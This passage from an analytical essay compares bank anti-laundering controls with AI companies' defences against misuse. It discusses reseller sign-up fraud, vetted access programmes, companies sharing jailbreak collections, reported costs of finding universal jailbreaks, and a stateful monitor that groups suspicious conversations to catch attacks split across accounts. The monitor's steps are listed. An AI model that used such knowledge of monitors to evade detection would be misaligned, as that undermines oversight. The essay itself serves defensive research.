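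Companies can catch the cruder operations. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that the identity company recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for an AI video service in one month from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 from each. A careful reseller would spread its sign-ups over many more addresses. Anthropic told reporters that it uses identity verification among other methods and works to disrupt resellers' networks, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*.

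Vetted access programmes, like Anthropic's for biologists, use identity checks to decide who gets a looser filter. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives approved security researchers abilities that ordinary accounts don't have. It follows the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). Applicants go through a government ID check and further screening (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). They also need a physical security key, which existing members had to have by October 1, 2026 (OpenAI, *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*). Members without one go back to ordinary access.

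This seems a better use of identity checks than applying them to everyone. A criminal can easily open an ordinary account with a fake identity, but a fake career in security research is harder to build. The security key also makes approved accounts harder to steal, but it doesn't stop members from misusing their access or lending it to someone else. Banks' experience with insiders suggests that a few people will do so for very little money.

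### Sharing what each company knows

When a launderer spreads money across five banks, each bank sees only part of the pattern. The BIS Innovation Hub, part of an institution owned by central banks, tested what banks could gain by combining their data. Its *Project Aurora* reports that analysing data together detected up to three times as much complex laundering as separate, rule-based systems did, with up to 80% fewer false positives. The data was synthetic and covered 29 institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts, according to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. These figures are the best results, so a real group of banks should expect smaller gains.

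Other studies support this. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) found that adding a suspicion signal shared between banks improved precision and reduced false positives. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found laundering groups that operated across institutions. Its data covered more than 200 million accounts and included payments between the payment company Alipay and another institution.

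Privacy law often limits what banks may exchange, so it matters how little they can share and still detect laundering. Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, tested this on IBM's simulated payment data. They divided the accounts among 4 to 32 institutions, which trained a common model by exchanging its parameters instead of customer data.

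They first found that banks already have much of the information they need. When a customer pays an account at another bank, both banks record the payment, so each can estimate from its own records how the outside account behaves. With four institutions, using those estimates raised F1 by a median of 0.275 compared with ignoring payments between institutions. The advantage persisted when the researchers divided the accounts among 32 institutions.

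Each bank could then share how many payments an outside account had received and how many it had sent. If a bank sees an account receive three payments from its customers, then learns that it received 240 in total, the account looks much more like a collection point for criminal money. With these counts, the model often did as well as one trained on all the banks' data combined. Sharing the model's more detailed internal description of each account helped only in some cases.

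The counts were also easier to protect. In a separate artificial test, adding enough random noise for strong privacy reduced the PR-AUC gain from sharing counts only from 0.047 to 0.042. Noise removed the benefit of sharing detailed descriptions before it gave meaningful privacy. But the simulated launderers never reacted to the sharing, and real ones could move money through banks outside the group, as the launderers did in Ni and colleagues' model.

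Singapore's COSMIC platform, launched in April 2024, lets six large banks exchange information about customers who show enough warning signs, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. The platform covers three risks, including the misuse of companies and of trade finance. Fintech News Singapore reports that it has led banks to file additional suspicious transaction reports and close a significant number of accounts, and that the regulator will add more banks and risks. This is better evidence than a simulation because real banks acted on the information. But the additional reports and closed accounts don't show how much laundering the platform prevented, because some of those customers may have been innocent and some of the guilty ones may have moved to a bank outside the platform.

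AI companies share information under a newer and looser arrangement than banks do. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Only members could take part, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. About a year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and planned to try sharing with companies outside the group. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models.

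The Forum says that sharing has helped its members improve their safeguards, but those safeguards are still not equally strong. Knowing about a weakness doesn't help much if a company doesn't spend the money to fix it. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The developer of Grok 4.5, the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests, is not a member. But Google is, and Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for its Gemini 3.1 Pro cost only $278. An expert-guided search found 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for the Claude and GPT models.

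AI companies also have a harder time than banks connecting suspicious activity across companies. Two banks that handle the same payment both have a record of it, so they can start by comparing those records. If someone gets part of an answer from Claude and the rest from Gemini, neither company has a record of the other's conversation. The companies can share lists of known jailbreaks and suspicious accounts, but they have no common record that links the two conversations.

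### Reviewing accounts after the event

The same problem arises when one person uses many accounts at the same company. At a bank, money usually has to move between accounts that are used together, and those payments link them. An AI user can combine answers from 50 accounts on a laptop, where the company can't see it happen.

One response is to judge each user's whole history instead of each conversation. *Magnet* (2026) proposes a detector that tracks the capabilities a user has gained across separate conversations, such as the parts of a working phishing kit. It assumes the user keeps to one account. A bank that made that assumption would miss a launderer who structures deposits through several people's accounts.

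In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for misuse split among several accounts. They found that, at modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack within one conversation, but only about 20% of those split across accounts.

Their own monitor works roughly as follows:

1. Give each conversation a suspicion score.
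2. Group it with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, have a language model read the most suspicious ones together and decide whether they belong to one attack.

In simulated traffic, this monitor caught split attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary one and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. During two months of testing by people who knew how it worked, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar wording on different accounts. Repeated probing can therefore expose an attacker, since 3,400 variations of a request form a large group of similar conversations even if they come from 34 accounts.

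The simulated traffic contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The monitor's advantage shrank as the proportion of harmless traffic grew, and that proportion is far higher on a real service. The result is a good reason to build such monitors, but a company shouldn't assume that one would catch attacks 30% earlier on its own traffic.

Companies already do some of this work by hand. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Anthropic publishes detailed misuse reports and the number of accounts it bans. A ban count has the same weakness as Singapore's count of closed accounts, since it doesn't show how many banned users came back under another name.

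### Do anti-laundering controls work at all?

The strongest objection to using banks as a model is that they recover little criminal money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering standards, said in November 2025 that more than 80% of the jurisdictions it has assessed have low or moderate effectiveness in recovering criminal assets (FATF, 2025). Its president said countries confiscate less than 2% of criminal proceeds, according to Hearty in *FATF president says countries are not confiscating the proceeds of criminal activity*. The Royal Gazette attributes an estimate of less than 1% to Interpol and the UN's drugs and crime office.

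The BIS Innovation Hub compares compliance costs of $274 billion with seizures of $20 billion to $50 billion. On those figures, banks and other firms spend between about $5 and $14 for every dollar that authorities seize. An AI company that copied this system might annoy many customers while stopping very little misuse.

These percentages are rough, because nobody can count the money that criminals successfully hide. They also measure the whole chain from detection to the courts. Suppose banks flag 40% of criminal money, investigators pursue 15% of what banks flag and freeze half of that, and courts permanently take 28% of what is frozen, the UK's figure. The share recovered is

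0.40 × 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.84%

Even if the banks flagged every criminal payment, the share recovered would rise only to 2.1%. A recovery rate near 1% could therefore come from terrible detectors or fairly good ones.

AI systems also have fewer steps between detecting misuse and stopping it. A bank that files a suspicious activity report often lets the payment go ahead and relies on someone else to act, whereas a misuse classifier blocks the answer itself. The low recovery rate is therefore a reason to worry about the parts of AI companies' defences that depend on follow-up, such as misuse reports and lists of suspicious accounts, but a poor argument against classifiers that block answers.

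Defenders of the controls reply that reports are also useful as evidence. The police and prosecutors' groups that opposed exemptions in the crypto bill represent more than 70,000 people and clearly want the controls. But they would want more information in any case, so their letter doesn't show how many prosecutions depend on it. The TD case partly supports the defenders. The bank's currency transaction reports left out Sze's name and didn't stop him from moving the cash he brought in, but they did document about $413 million of it.

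The other reply is that controls deter crime by making it less profitable. Compliance Week's *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role* reports that FATF's guidance suggests confiscation deters criminals more than prison does, but this is weak support if criminals keep 98% or more of their money. Laundering fees are better evidence. AudiA6's customers paid 3% to 10% for money with a low risk score, several times the share that authorities confiscate. They would have had little reason to pay for a good score if exchanges had not been checking. So the controls probably cost criminals considerably more than authorities confiscate, although even a 10% fee leaves criminals with most of their money.

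Making misuse harder and more expensive should also discourage people who misuse AI for profit, such as ransomware writers. It may do less to stop someone who wants to kill people and doesn't care about profit. To stop that person, a filter has to make the attempt require more time, money or skill than they have.
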